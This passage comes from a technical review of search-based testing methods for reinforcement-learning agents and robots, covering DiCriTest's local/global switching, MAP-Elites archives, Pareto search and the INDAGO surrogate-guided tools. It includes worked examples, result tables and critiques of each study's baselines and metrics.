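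Two cells are neighbours if they are at most one interval apart on every parameter, diagonals included, so a cell in the middle of a two-dimensional grid has eight neighbours. Neighbours are defined this way because risk tends to spread across cell boundaries. If a car that starts 0.5 metres from the kerb hits it, a car that starts 0.6 metres away may also hit it at a slightly different steering angle.

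### One switching decision

Suppose a tester divides the intruder's starting distance into five intervals and its bearing into four. The window is W = 100 tests, the threshold is θ = 0.10, and α = 0.8. Directed steps use only the most critical cell, which keeps the arithmetic short.

The last 100 tests contain 12 failures, so R = 0.12 and the tool stays in local mode. The drone passes the next ten tests, and the ten that drop out of the window include three failures. The window now contains nine failures, so R falls to 0.09 and the tool switches to global mode.

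By then the search has tested 11 of the 20 cells. One has 12 failures in 40 tests, a criticality of 0.30. Another has one failure in three tests, a criticality of 0.33, and so ranks first. Three of its eight neighbours are untested. If the random number is 0.35, the tool picks one of those three, and if it is 0.91, the tool picks one of all nine untested cells. The chance of landing in a given untested neighbour is

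0.8/3 + 0.2/9 = 0.289,

and the chance for each of the other six untested cells is 0.2/9 = 0.022. A neighbour of the riskiest cell is thus 13 times as likely to get the next test.

The ranking in this example is based on three tests. A cell with one test and one failure would have a criticality of 1, the highest possible, and would outrank both. So whenever global mode finds a failure in a new cell, that cell goes to the top of the list, and its neighbours are likely to come next. The search then spreads from the failure one cell at a time, which may be why Chu and colleagues saw bands of failures in their plots.

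After one test passes in a cell, global mode never returns to that cell, because it picks only untested ones. Suppose the unit square with the two failure circles from the earlier example is divided into a 10-by-10 grid. The smaller circle, with a radius of 0.02, lies inside one cell and fills 12.6% of it. A single test in that cell misses the circle 87% of the time. After that, only local mode can find the circle, and only if the pool contains a scenario close enough to it.

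### Results on five agents

Each method in the comparison got the same number of tests. Of the failure counts below, Chu and colleagues report only the 973 for ACAS Xu. The others are reconstructions, the smallest whole numbers that fit the reported percentages and counts of occupied cells.

| Agent | Tests | Random testing | MDPFuzz | DiCriTest | Gain over MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 100,000 | 358 | 799 | 973 | 21.78% |
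| Coop Navi | 10,000 | 783 | 1,279 | 1,673 | 30.81% |
| BipedalWalker | 1,000 | 110 | 126 | 151 | 19.84% |
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 600 | not run | 18 | 51 | 183.33% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 600 | not run | 122 | 153 | 25.41% |

The headline gain of 56.23% is the mean of the last column, and one agent accounts for most of it. Without that agent the mean is about 24%, and the median of all five is 25%. That agent's gain of 183.33% may also be based on very few failures. It is a ratio of 17 to 6, which could be as few as 51 failures against 18.

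In the 2026 journal version, Chu and colleagues report a higher average gain of 71.37%, again over five agents. The abstract, which now calls the cells "cubes", doesn't give figures for individual agents or explain the increase. The five gains must total about 357 percentage points, 76 more than in the preprint. If MDPFuzz really found only 18 failures on the first CARLA agent, DiCriTest could account for the increase by finding 14 more failures on that agent than it did in the preprint. New settings or a different baseline could also explain it.

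DiCriTest found 172% more failures than random testing on ACAS Xu, 114% more on Coop Navi and 37% more on BipedalWalker. The team left random testing out of the CARLA experiments because vehicles there can start only at positions from a fixed library. That is a weak reason, since a tester can draw positions from the library at random, and Kang and colleagues did run random testing in CARLA.

These agents also fail often. On Coop Navi, about 78 per 1,000 random tests failed, whereas Pang and colleagues' guided search found 0.15 crashes per 1,000 tests on the testbed of the same name. The oracle probably explains much of this gap, because DiCriTest also counts a run as a failure if the agents do not complete their task. Either way, the gains were measured in a setting where failures are easy to find.

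The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Chu and colleagues adapted the public MDPFuzz code for their experiments, but they do not mention the faults that Mazouni and Gotlieb found in it, two of which affect Coop Navi and one BipedalWalker. If those faults remained, the gains on these two agents come partly from comparing DiCriTest with faulty code. On ACAS Xu, MDPFuzz without its density score found about 175% more failures than the full version in the replication, a far larger improvement than DiCriTest's 22%. DiCriTest keeps the density score, and Chu and colleagues did not test MDPFuzz without it.

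### When the switch fires

Chu and colleagues describe the window and the threshold as adaptive, but they list a fixed window and threshold for each agent and give no formula for changing them.

On ACAS Xu, the window is 1,000 tests and the threshold is 0.001, which is one failure per window. Global mode therefore starts only after 1,000 tests in a row without a failure. Random testing alone produced three or four failures per 1,000 tests on this agent, so local mode can end up finding far fewer failures than random testing would before the tool switches. A more natural threshold would be the failure rate the tester expects from global mode, since that is what the tool gains by switching.

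The same settings also make visits to global mode short. The first failure brings R back up to the threshold, and the published pseudocode then selects local mode for at least the next 1,000 tests or so. If global mode finds failures about as often as random testing does, a visit lasts 280 tests on average, and global mode would account for at most about a fifth of the campaign.

For the other agents, the threshold is close to DiCriTest's own average failure rate. On BipedalWalker, for example, the tool stays in local mode only if the last 100 tests include at least 14 failures, and it averaged about 15 per 100. Even if the true failure rate never changed, a window of 100 tests would contain fewer than 14 failures about a third of the time. Noise therefore probably causes many of the switches on this agent. A longer window would reduce the noise, but the whole campaign has only 1,000 tests.

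The thresholds of 0.001, 0.1, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.2 also suggest that someone tuned them to each agent. A tester doesn't know a new agent's failure rate in advance. The tool spends nearly all its time in global mode if the threshold is too high, and never leaves local mode if it is too low.

### Whether the failures are more varied

The diversity results depend on what "coverage" means. The printed formula counts every tested cell, but the text describes coverage as the spread of critical scenarios, which would mean counting only cells that contain a failure.

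| Agent | Random testing | MDPFuzz | DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 303 | 98 | 135 |
| Coop Navi | 783 | 473 | 645 |
| BipedalWalker | 110 | 123 | 151 |
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | not run | 9 | 42 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | not run | 14 | 67 |

If the formula is right, random testing's lead on ACAS Xu and Coop Navi shows only that it searched widely. If the text is right, random testing found failures in more places than DiCriTest did, even though it found far fewer failures in total.

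The results fit the text better. On BipedalWalker, the smallest failure counts that fit the published percentages are 110 for random testing and 151 for DiCriTest, the same as the cell counts. Counting every tested cell would instead give random testing a figure close to 1,000, because nearly every run would fall in its own cell.

On this reading, random testing's 358 failures on ACAS Xu fell in 303 cells, an average of 1.2 per cell. DiCriTest averaged 7.2 and MDPFuzz 8.2, so DiCriTest's failures were slightly less repetitive than MDPFuzz's and much more repetitive than random testing's. On BipedalWalker, nearly every failure fell in a different cell, so coverage there is almost the same as the number of failures.

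The best evidence for DiCriTest's variety comes from the CARLA agent trained by imitation. The reconstructed failure counts are fairly close, at 153 and 122, but DiCriTest's failures occupied 67 cells and MDPFuzz's only 14. DiCriTest's failures were also further apart on average than MDPFuzz's, by 13% on this agent and 35% on the other CARLA agent. The average distance was nearly the same on Coop Navi and 11% lower on ACAS Xu, which Chu and colleagues attribute to the search filling in neighbouring risky cells.

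Their third measure is the average density of the trajectories under the model borrowed from MDPFuzz, where a lower value means more varied behaviour. The text and the table disagree on the results. The reductions on ACAS Xu, Coop Navi and the imitation-trained driver are 28.6%, 19.3% and 34.7% in the text, but the values in the table work out to 26%, 99.5% and 97%. The density on the other two agents is described in the text as slightly higher than MDPFuzz's, but in the table it is 32% higher on BipedalWalker and about 4,100 times higher on the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning.

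Mazouni and Gotlieb found that this score's values are mostly either near zero or enormous, so a few trajectories can determine the average, and jumps of this size are to be expected. The team attributes the two increases to the same kind of failure appearing in different parts of the parameter space. That is possible, but this reading treats lower density as variety and higher density as discovery, so no result could count against the tool. Clustering the failing trajectories would be a better check.

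### The split between risky neighbours and untested cells

The setting α controls how often global mode stays near known failures. The team tried six values on ACAS Xu, with 100,000 tests each:

| α | Failures | Cells covered | Average distance | Average density (× 10⁻³) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 752 | 98 | 6,776 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 585 | 113 | 7,343 | 8.74 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 636 | 111 | 7,530 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
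| 0.6 | 718 | 130 | 6,702 | 1.94 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 973 | 135 | 6,211 | 4.05 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 820 | 150 | 6,370 | 1.01 | 0.64 |

The table only partly supports Chu and colleagues' conclusion that a high α gives more failures and less spatial diversity, while a low α does the opposite. The number of failures drops from 752 to 585 as α rises from 0 to 0.2, climbs to 973 at 0.8, then drops again. Coverage is lowest at α = 0, where the tool picks untested cells from the whole grid, and highest at α = 1, where it picks only neighbours of risky cells. Only average distance roughly fits their conclusion.

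Coverage may be high at α = 1 because neighbours of risky cells are more likely to contain failures, so each directed step has a better chance of adding a cell to the count. The result could also be due to chance. The value of α has no effect in local mode, which probably accounts for most of the tests on this agent, and the table does not report the variation between repetitions. Failures also tend to come in bursts from one productive seed, so two campaigns with identical settings could differ a great deal.

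The team chose α = 0.8, which scored 0.66 against 0.64 for α = 1 on a combined measure. They set the measure's weights themselves, giving half to the number of failures. The main comparison reuses the same α = 0.8 campaign, which found 973 failures. At four of the six α settings, DiCriTest found fewer failures than MDPFuzz's 799, and its average over all six was 747. The reported 22% gain on ACAS Xu therefore depends on picking the best setting after seeing the results. A fair test would choose α on one agent and measure the gain on another.

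### The grid in many dimensions

An interior cell has 3^N − 1 neighbours, because each of the N parameters can move down one interval, stay the same or move up one, and the cell itself is excluded. As N grows, the number of neighbours soon becomes unmanageable. The table uses Mazouni and Gotlieb's parameter counts for the testbeds.

| Parameters | Neighbours of one cell | DiCriTest's test budget |
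|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | |
| 4 (ACAS Xu) | 80 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 242 | |
| 12 (Coop Navi) | 531,440 | 10,000 |
| 15 (BipedalWalker) | 14.3 million | 1,000 |
| 17 | 129 million | |
| 406 (CARLA) | about 5 × 10¹⁹³ | 600 |

A program can avoid listing all these cells by randomly moving each parameter up, down or not at all, then checking whether the resulting cell is untested. With 15 parameters and 1,000 tests, the cell will almost always be untested.

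The loss of guidance is harder to avoid. In 15 dimensions, a random neighbour differs from the risky cell in ten parameters on average, so the two scenarios are hardly similar. If the failure depends on only two parameters, one neighbour in nine keeps both in the same interval. The list of untested cells also stops helping, because nearly every cell is untested and a random draw from the whole space would work as well.

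Coarser intervals do not solve the problem. With two intervals per parameter, every cell is a neighbour of every other cell, so α has no effect. Chu and colleagues do not state how many intervals they used, so it is unclear how much the neighbour rule contributed on any agent except perhaps ACAS Xu, which has only four parameters. The grid makes the coordinates coarser but keeps one for every parameter, so it does not reduce the number of dimensions, although they call it a form of dimensionality reduction.

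A tester could instead count two cells as neighbours only if they differ in a single parameter. An interior cell then has 2N neighbours, or 30 with 15 parameters. Testing them would also show which parameters affect the failure, and the tester could rebuild the grid with only those. However, the search would take longer to reach cells that differ in several parameters.

### A coin flip instead of a trigger

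A tool can also mix local and global search in fixed proportions, with no trigger for switching. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, IRTest. It uses a surrogate model f(s), a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from a run's starting conditions. With probability ε, IRTest draws a scenario from p, the distribution that describes ordinary conditions. Otherwise it keeps drawing from p until the surrogate predicts a failure probability above a cutoff, usually 0.5.

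The "dual mode" in the title is a separate choice about how the surrogate learns, which the tester makes before the campaign based on how many tests can be run. If many are available, the tool retrains the whole network after every 5,000 tests. If few are available, it combines several surrogates trained on different agents and fits only the weight given to each.

Yang and colleagues mainly measured how well the surrogate predicts failures. Precision is the share of flagged scenarios that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures that the surrogate flags. Average precision combines the two over all cutoffs, and a perfect predictor scores 1. After 150,000 tests with retraining, average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.16 in a pursuit game called PredatorPrey, from 0.12 to 0.59 on Coop Navi and from 0.18 to 0.27 on BipedalWalker. At 12 seconds a run, 150,000 tests in CARLA would take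 three weeks. The team had also used datasets of 500,000 to a million runs of other agents for the initial training.

On Coop Navi, most of the advantage of the mode for small budgets came from a surrogate that a tester with a new agent would not have. After 10,000 tests, the mode's weighted combination of three surrogates scored 0.54, while the retrained network scored 0.21. But the team had trained one of the three surrogates on the agent under test, and that surrogate scored 0.67 by itself. The combination already scored 0.47 with equal weights, before any testing.

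The experiments with ε are more informative, because they show what happens without global exploration. With ε = 0 on BipedalWalker, the tool tested only scenarios that the surrogate already predicted to be risky. Recall fell from 41% to 4% over the campaign, so by the end the surrogate missed most of the failures. This is the same repetition trap, with a learned predictor in place of a seed pool. With ε = 0.2, the tool drew a fifth of its tests at random, which made the other tests more productive. Recall was 27%, and precision was 35%, compared with 30% with ε = 0.

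On Coop Navi, using more random tests by raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 increased final recall from 44% to 67% but reduced precision from 72% to 47%. Since the tool follows the surrogate in only half of its tests at ε = 0.5, the share of all tests that the surrogate guides to a real failure would fall from about 68% to 23%.

IRTest's sampling rule always keeps some global exploration, and it needs no window or failure-rate threshold. However, it uses the same share of tests on random scenarios even when the local search is doing well. Chu and colleagues did not compare their switch with choosing the mode at random while keeping the same share of tests in global mode, which would have tested whether the switch is worth the added complexity. They also did not run a comparison with the switch turned off.

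### Switching within a run

*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MASTest, a tool that tests teams of agents and changes its own behaviour during a run. Its reward favours varied behaviour, both by individual agents and by the team as a whole. When the run reaches a critical state, the tool alters an action to provoke a failure. It can therefore find failures that depend on an event partway through a run, which DiCriTest may never produce by changing the starting conditions.

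On Coop Navi, MASTest found 71% to 300% more failure patterns than the tools Ma and colleagues compared it with, and the average distance between failures was 30% to 104% greater. On the strategy game StarCraft II, it found 50% to 500% more patterns, and the average distance was 74% to 370% greater. The number of patterns may be small, since going from one to six is already a 500% increase.

If the altered action belongs to one of the agents under test, the resulting failure shows how badly the team copes with a mistake at that moment. To find out whether the agent would ever make that mistake on its own, the tester has to run the unaltered agent from the same state.

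## Keeping an archive of different failures

AV-Fuzzer and DiCriTest spread their tests by choosing when to leave an area. A tester can also build variety into the rule for what the search keeps. An archive, unlike a seed pool, keeps only scenarios that differ from one another. The best-known archive method, MAP-Elites, keeps the most critical scenario for each kind of behaviour. Pareto methods score scenarios on both criticality and difference, and keep those with the best combinations of the two.

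### One scenario per cell

MAP-Elites belongs to quality-diversity search, a family of algorithms that grew out of novelty search and look for many good solutions of different kinds. For a tester, a good solution is a critical scenario. The tester chooses a few features of a run, such as which way the drone turned and how fast the intruder closed in, and divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid of cells. DiCriTest's grid divides up the scenario parameters, but the features in MAP-Elites usually describe what happened in the run, so the tester has to run a scenario to learn which cell it belongs to.

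The search then works like this:

1. Draw some scenarios at random, run the agent in each, and store them by the rule in step 4.
2. Pick a stored scenario at random, giving every occupied cell the same chance.
3. Change it slightly, run the agent, and record the criticality score and the features.
4. Find the cell that matches the features. If it is empty, store the new scenario there. If it is occupied, keep the more critical of the two scenarios and discard the other.
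5. Return to step 2 until the test budget runs out.

Suppose the archive for the drone looks like this. Each number is the closest approach in feet, with both aircraft at the same height, so anything below 500 is a failure.

| Drone's turn | Slow closing speed | Fast closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 620 | 430 |
| None | 900 | empty |
| Right | 480 | 710 |

The search changes the 430-foot failure slightly and gets another fast left-turn failure at 450 feet, which it discards. It changes the 430-foot scenario again, and this time the drone flies straight on and passes at 800 feet. This is safer, but the cell is empty, so the search stores the scenario. Later it changes the 800-foot scenario, and the drone again flies straight on but passes at 460 feet. This new kind of failure replaces the 800-foot pass. A greedy search would have rejected the 800-foot pass and missed the 460-foot failure.

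The grid also limits repetition. All fast left-turn failures share one cell, no matter how many the search finds, so once all six cells are full, the search starts from that cell one time in six. It starts from the slow encounter at 900 feet just as often, even if the drone never fails in that way. Templier and colleagues found that, on a walking robot, MAP-Elites spread its runs almost evenly over the behaviour space. A tester should also keep a separate log of every failure, since the discarded one at 450 feet may have had a different cause from the one at 430 feet.

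Researchers usually summarise an archive by its coverage, the share of cells that are occupied, and by its QD-score, the sum of the criticality scores in all M cells:

QD = Σᵢ f(xᵢ), for i = 1 to M,

where xᵢ is the scenario in cell i, a higher f means a more critical run, and an empty cell adds zero. Two near misses can add more to this sum than one failure, so a high QD-score does not by itself mean many failures.

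### A robot arm that guesses its user's goal

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes an early use of MAP-Elites for testing. A user steers a robot arm towards one of two bottles with a joystick. The arm infers from the joystick commands which bottle the user wants, and helps by moving towards it. Each scenario has nine parameters, which set the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors in a simulated user's path. The criticality score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle. If the arm hasn't reached it after ten seconds, the run ends as a failure.

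They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, which optimises the criticality score directly. They ran each method five times, with 10,000 scenarios per run. The table gives average coverage, with the QD-score in brackets. "Rationality" measures how consistently the user's commands point at the right bottle.

| Features | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and rationality | 22.3% (3,464) | 24.8% (4,540) | 62.8% (10,128) |
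| Bottle distance and size of errors | 48.4% (7,782) | 38.9% (7,422) | 63.0% (11,216) |
| The same, with three bottles | 41.9% (7,586) | 34.5% (7,265) | 57.4% (11,204) |

Random sampling fills few cells because uniformly sampled parameters do not give uniformly distributed features. Most pairs of randomly placed bottles, for example, are a middling distance apart. Dividing each QD-score by the number of occupied cells gives the average duration of a stored scenario. In the second row, this is 7.6 seconds for CMA-ES, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random sampling. The order is the same in the other two rows, so direct optimisation with CMA-ES found the most critical scenarios on average. MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score because it filled far more cells. That lead is to be expected, since only MAP-Elites was trying to fill them.

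The failures themselves are better evidence. Some were predictable, such as the arm choosing the wrong bottle when the user's commands were very noisy. But the arm also got stuck at the nearer bottle when one bottle stood directly behind the other, even with an almost perfect user. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to a cost function that drops near any bottle, which made the arm almost certain that the nearest bottle was the goal. When they removed the drop, the arm reached the right bottle. The simulated user also contributed to the failure, because its commands weakened near each point on its path. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick harder.

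Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so the failures were not products of the simulator. This does not show how often users would encounter them. They also tested a simpler assistant, which averages the user's command with the robot's. It hit an obstacle when the user steered around one side and the robot steered around the other.

### Quality-diversity search on reinforcement-learning agents

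Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same idea on three trained agents. (The team includes both Mazouni and Gotlieb, who replicated MDPFuzz.) They compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with MDPFuzz and random testing, giving each method 5,000 tests and repeating every campaign ten times. A low total reward counted as critical. The archive had 50 by 50 cells, with these features:

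- Lunar Lander: the horizontal position and vertical speed at which the craft first touches the ground.
- BipedalWalker: the robot's distance from the goal and the angle of its body, both averaged over the run.
- Taxi: the number of actions before picking up the passenger, and the number from there to the drop-off.

The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing. The Lunar Lander gains and the 12% for Taxi are the highest reported.

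| Agent | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | +206% | +152% | no difference |
| BipedalWalker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three agents. Its gain on Lunar Lander is notable because other reward-guided tools had done no better than random testing on that agent. Novelty search, which ignores the reward, also did well there, so much of the gain probably came from the features. However, the comparison used MDPFuzz with its density score, and the simpler version without it might have done better.

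The evidence on variety is weaker. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites' failures filled 189% more cells than random testing's. That is close to the increase in the number of failures, so each failure was about as likely to fall in a new cell as one found by random testing. On the other two agents, neither archive method's failures filled significantly more cells than random testing's. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults, since by this measure it did so on one agent out of three.

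Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the runs ended, which does not depend on the grid. On Lunar Lander, the endpoints of the archive methods' failing runs were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. The team attributes this to the craft touching down in many different places and at different speeds, then sliding into the same edge of the terrain. Whether an engineer would count these as many failures or one depends on whether they are studying the landings or the final crash. On Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but their endpoints were up to 50% further apart than those from random testing.

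QDFuzz, the archive tool in Kang and colleagues' comparison, also had mixed results. It produced slightly more trajectory clusters than random testing on BipedalWalker and fewer in CARLA.

### Keeping a Pareto front

A Pareto method needs no grid. It gives each scenario a criticality score and a diversity score, and never adds the two together. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The scenarios that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm of this kind, works as follows:

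1. Start with N scenarios and give each its two scores.
2. Sort them into fronts. The Pareto front comes first. Set it aside, find the scenarios that nothing left dominates, and continue until every scenario has a front.
3. Within each front, measure how isolated each scenario is. For each score, take the gap between its neighbours on either side and divide by the front's range on that score, then add the two results. This sum is the crowding distance. Scenarios at the ends of a front get an infinite value.
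4. Choose each parent by drawing two scenarios at random and taking the one from the better front, or the more isolated one if they share a front.
5. Recombine and mutate the parents to make N new scenarios, and score them.
6. Pool old and new scenarios and keep the best N, taking whole fronts in order. If a front does not fit, keep its most isolated members.
7. Return to step 2.

Here is a small example, with a predicted failure probability as the criticality score and the distance from earlier tests as the diversity score:

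| Scenario | Failure probability | Distance from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.50 |

C dominates F, and the five scenarios other than F form the Pareto front. The crowding distance of B is (0.95 − 0.80)/0.75 + (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95, compared with 1.03 for C and 1.05 for D. If there were room for only four scenarios, the algorithm would drop B.

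If the tester can run only one of the five, a sensible choice is the knee point, where improving either score further means giving up a lot of the other. A common way to find it is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 along the front, draw a line between the two ends, and take the scenario furthest from the line. The distances from the line are 0.22 for B, 0.39 for C and 0.19 for D, so C is the knee. Compared with C, A has a failure probability 0.15 higher but a distance score 0.60 lower, and E has a distance score 0.20 higher but a failure probability 0.60 lower. The agent would probably pass E even though it is on the front, so a tester who ran the whole front would use some of the budget on scenarios that are unusual but unlikely to make the agent fail.

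### INDAGO and the training log

A Pareto search with 50 scenarios and 50 generations scores about 2,500 scenarios, which would take over eight hours in a simulator at 12 seconds a run. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, avoid most of this simulation time by using data that developers already have from training. During training, an agent encounters thousands of scenarios and fails in some of them. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network on the log of these scenarios to predict the probability of failure from the scenario alone. It leaves out the earliest episodes, because an agent that still acts at random fails in almost every scenario.

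INDAGO then searches for scenarios with a high predicted probability of failure. It uses the network's gradient to find the parameter that affects the prediction most, and changes that parameter in the direction that raises the predicted probability. The simulator runs only the final result of each search. The agents tested were a parking car, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding track. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. "Filtered sampling" draws many random scenarios and runs the one with the highest prediction, as Uesato and colleagues did. Both INDAGO versions start from failures in the training log.

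| Agent | Random testing | Filtered sampling | INDAGO, hill climbing | INDAGO, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but those found by hill climbing, which improves one scenario at a time, were more varied. On the driving agent, the entropy of the failing trajectories was 0.87 for hill climbing and 0.13 for the genetic algorithm. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing for this reason. When they trained the agents further on the failing scenarios, the agents learned to pass all of them, so the scenarios were solvable.

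A much simpler method, replaying failures from the later part of training, did surprisingly well. It produced 31 failures on the parking agent, more than either version of INDAGO. It produced 13 on the driving agent and 1 on the humanoid. Replay cannot find anything new, but it needs no search, and its failures were often different from INDAGO's.

### INDAGO-Nexus and its second objective

INDAGO's score contains nothing that rewards variety. Bartlett and colleagues added that in INDAGO-Nexus, which searches for scenarios with two high scores:

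- O₁ = s(e), the surrogate's predicted probability of failure in scenario e.
- O₂ = the distance between e and the archive of scenarios already chosen for testing.

Each search starts with 50 scenarios, seeded with failures from training. NSGA-II or AGE-MOEA, a similar algorithm with a different survival score, then evolves them for up to 50 generations. To detect when the search has stopped improving, the tool tracks the hypervolume, the area the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. In the example above, that area is 0.675 with zero on both scores as the reference point. A new scenario increases the area only if nothing on the front matches or dominates that scenario. If the hypervolume changes by less than 0.000005 over ten generations, the tool adds one scenario from the front to the archive and starts again with a new population. The simulator runs the archived scenarios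 at the end.

The growing archive pushes each new search away from scenarios already chosen. Unlike fitness sharing, it needs no radius for deciding which scenarios are too similar. One of the two distance measures, the mean distance to every archived scenario, favours extremes, as mean pairwise distance does, and can score an exact copy above an untested scenario. Suppose a single parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the archive holds two scenarios at 0 and one at 1. A copy of the scenario at 1 has a mean distance of 0.67, while an untested scenario at 0.5 has a mean distance of 0.50. The other measure, the distance to the nearest cluster of archived scenarios after principal component analysis, largely avoids this problem.

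Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus and the genetic version of INDAGO 50 times on each agent. The table gives medians. Each cluster of failing trajectories counts as one kind of failure.

| Agent | Kinds: INDAGO | Kinds: Nexus | Scenario entropy: INDAGO | Scenario entropy: Nexus | Trajectory entropy: INDAGO | Trajectory entropy: Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
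| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

In parking, INDAGO-Nexus made the intended trade-off, finding fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more kinds. On the humanoid, the medians were one failure for INDAGO-Nexus and two for INDAGO, too few to show much variety. The 83% gain in driving is less certain than it sounds because results varied widely between runs. Over 50 runs, the interquartile range was six kinds of failure for INDAGO-Nexus and three for INDAGO. INDAGO-Nexus's driving scenarios were also no more varied than INDAGO's, although O₂ rewards scenarios for being different.

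The bigger weakness is the choice of baseline. Bartlett and colleagues compared the tool with the genetic version because that had found the most failures in the earlier study. Hill climbing had found more varied failures, so it would have been a harder test of a tool built for variety. They also did not compare the tool with replayed training failures.

They also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure 18% sooner on parking, 36% sooner on the humanoid and 67% sooner on driving. INDAGO's times barely varied over 50 runs, which suggests a fixed search limit set them. Some driving experiments ran on a different computer and finished considerably faster, so the 67% may partly reflect the hardware.

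The choice of scenario to archive mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On parking with the cluster-based distance, archiving the knee point gave a median of 10 failures of 7 kinds, while archiving the scenario with the highest predicted failure probability gave 7 failures of 4 kinds. A search that maximizes a surrogate's prediction tends to end up where the surrogate is overconfident, which may explain the lower counts. On the driving agent, archiving the scenario with the highest prediction did slightly better than archiving the knee point, with 6 kinds of failure against 5 or 5.5.

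### Features chosen in advance

An archive separates failures only by the features the tester chose. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023), a person and a robot arm share a workspace, and the arm must work on a different object from the person. One feature was the highest probability that the arm gave to a wrong guess about the person's goal. According to *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), this feature fills the archive both with failures caused by wrong guesses and with failures in which the arm guessed correctly. In one failure where the arm guessed correctly, it came close to its joint limits and lost time planning a new route. Without that feature, a slower failure caused by a wrong guess could have replaced this one in the archive.

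Mazouni and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters, using four pairs on BipedalWalker. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing. Novelty search varied more, from about 20% fewer to 90% more, because it searches without a criticality score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest choosing features in rounds. After seeing the arm stop at the nearer bottle, for example, a tester could add a feature for how closely the bottles line up.

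Each added feature multiplies the number of cells, as each added parameter does on DiCriTest's grid. With 50 intervals each, two features give 2,500 cells and four give 6.25 million. Two scenarios then rarely fall in the same cell, and the archive becomes an ordinary seed pool. To prevent this, the tester can fix the number of cells, say at 1,000, by spreading that many points evenly over the feature space and assigning each scenario to the nearest one. The archive then stays small, but with many features each cell covers a wide range of behaviour. Alternatively, a program can learn a few features from the trajectories. Bhatt and colleagues propose methods of both kinds for scenario testing, but their own experiments used only two features at a time.

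Pareto methods don't need a grid, but they still need a way to measure distance. INDAGO-Nexus measures the distance between scenarios, so differences in irrelevant parameters can make a known failure look new.

### Lucky failures in noisy simulators

If chance affects the outcome, an archive tends to keep scenarios that failed by luck. Suppose 50 scenarios fall in one cell, and each has a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%. The archive then records that scenario as a failure, even though the agent succeeds in it 98% of the time. Running the scenario again would usually show this, but MAP-Elites never reruns stored scenarios. Noise can also change a run's features, so the same scenario may land in a different cell each time.

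Biagiola and Tonella ran each humanoid and driving scenario ten times and counted it as a failure only if more than half of the runs failed. This removes almost all chance failures but takes ten times as many runs. It also discards a scenario in which a car crashes three times out of ten, which most engineers would want to see. Recording the failure rate would keep that information.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe methods used in other fields that take less computation. A search can run few repetitions at first and more as the archive improves, or estimate a scenario's score partly from similar scenarios. A variant called Deep-Grid MAP-Elites keeps several scenarios in each cell, so one lucky run has less influence. Mazouni and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the simulator's random numbers. Every failure then recurs on replay, but the search can find only the failures that occur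 with those numbers.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A surrogate saves time by filtering out most scenarios before simulation, but it also filters out the failures it misses. On held-out data from the training logs, INDAGO's networks identified 17% of the failures on parking, 48% on the humanoid and 12% on driving. Of their failure predictions, 24%, 62% and 25% were correct, respectively. INDAGO still beat random testing, because a search needs only a rough direction. But the search never tests regions that the surrogate wrongly rates as safe, which was also a problem for IRTest without random tests.

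A graded score helps when the log contains few useful failures. For a second set of agents, Biagiola and Tonella trained a surrogate to predict how close each run came to failure, such as how low the humanoid's body dropped. Hill climbing with this surrogate found 12 failures on the humanoid and 10 on the driving agent, compared with 3 on each when the surrogate predicted only pass or fail. On parking, both versions found 3. The graded score there was the length of the run, and a long run may only mean that the car started far from its space.

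Bhatt and colleagues instead correct the surrogate during the search:

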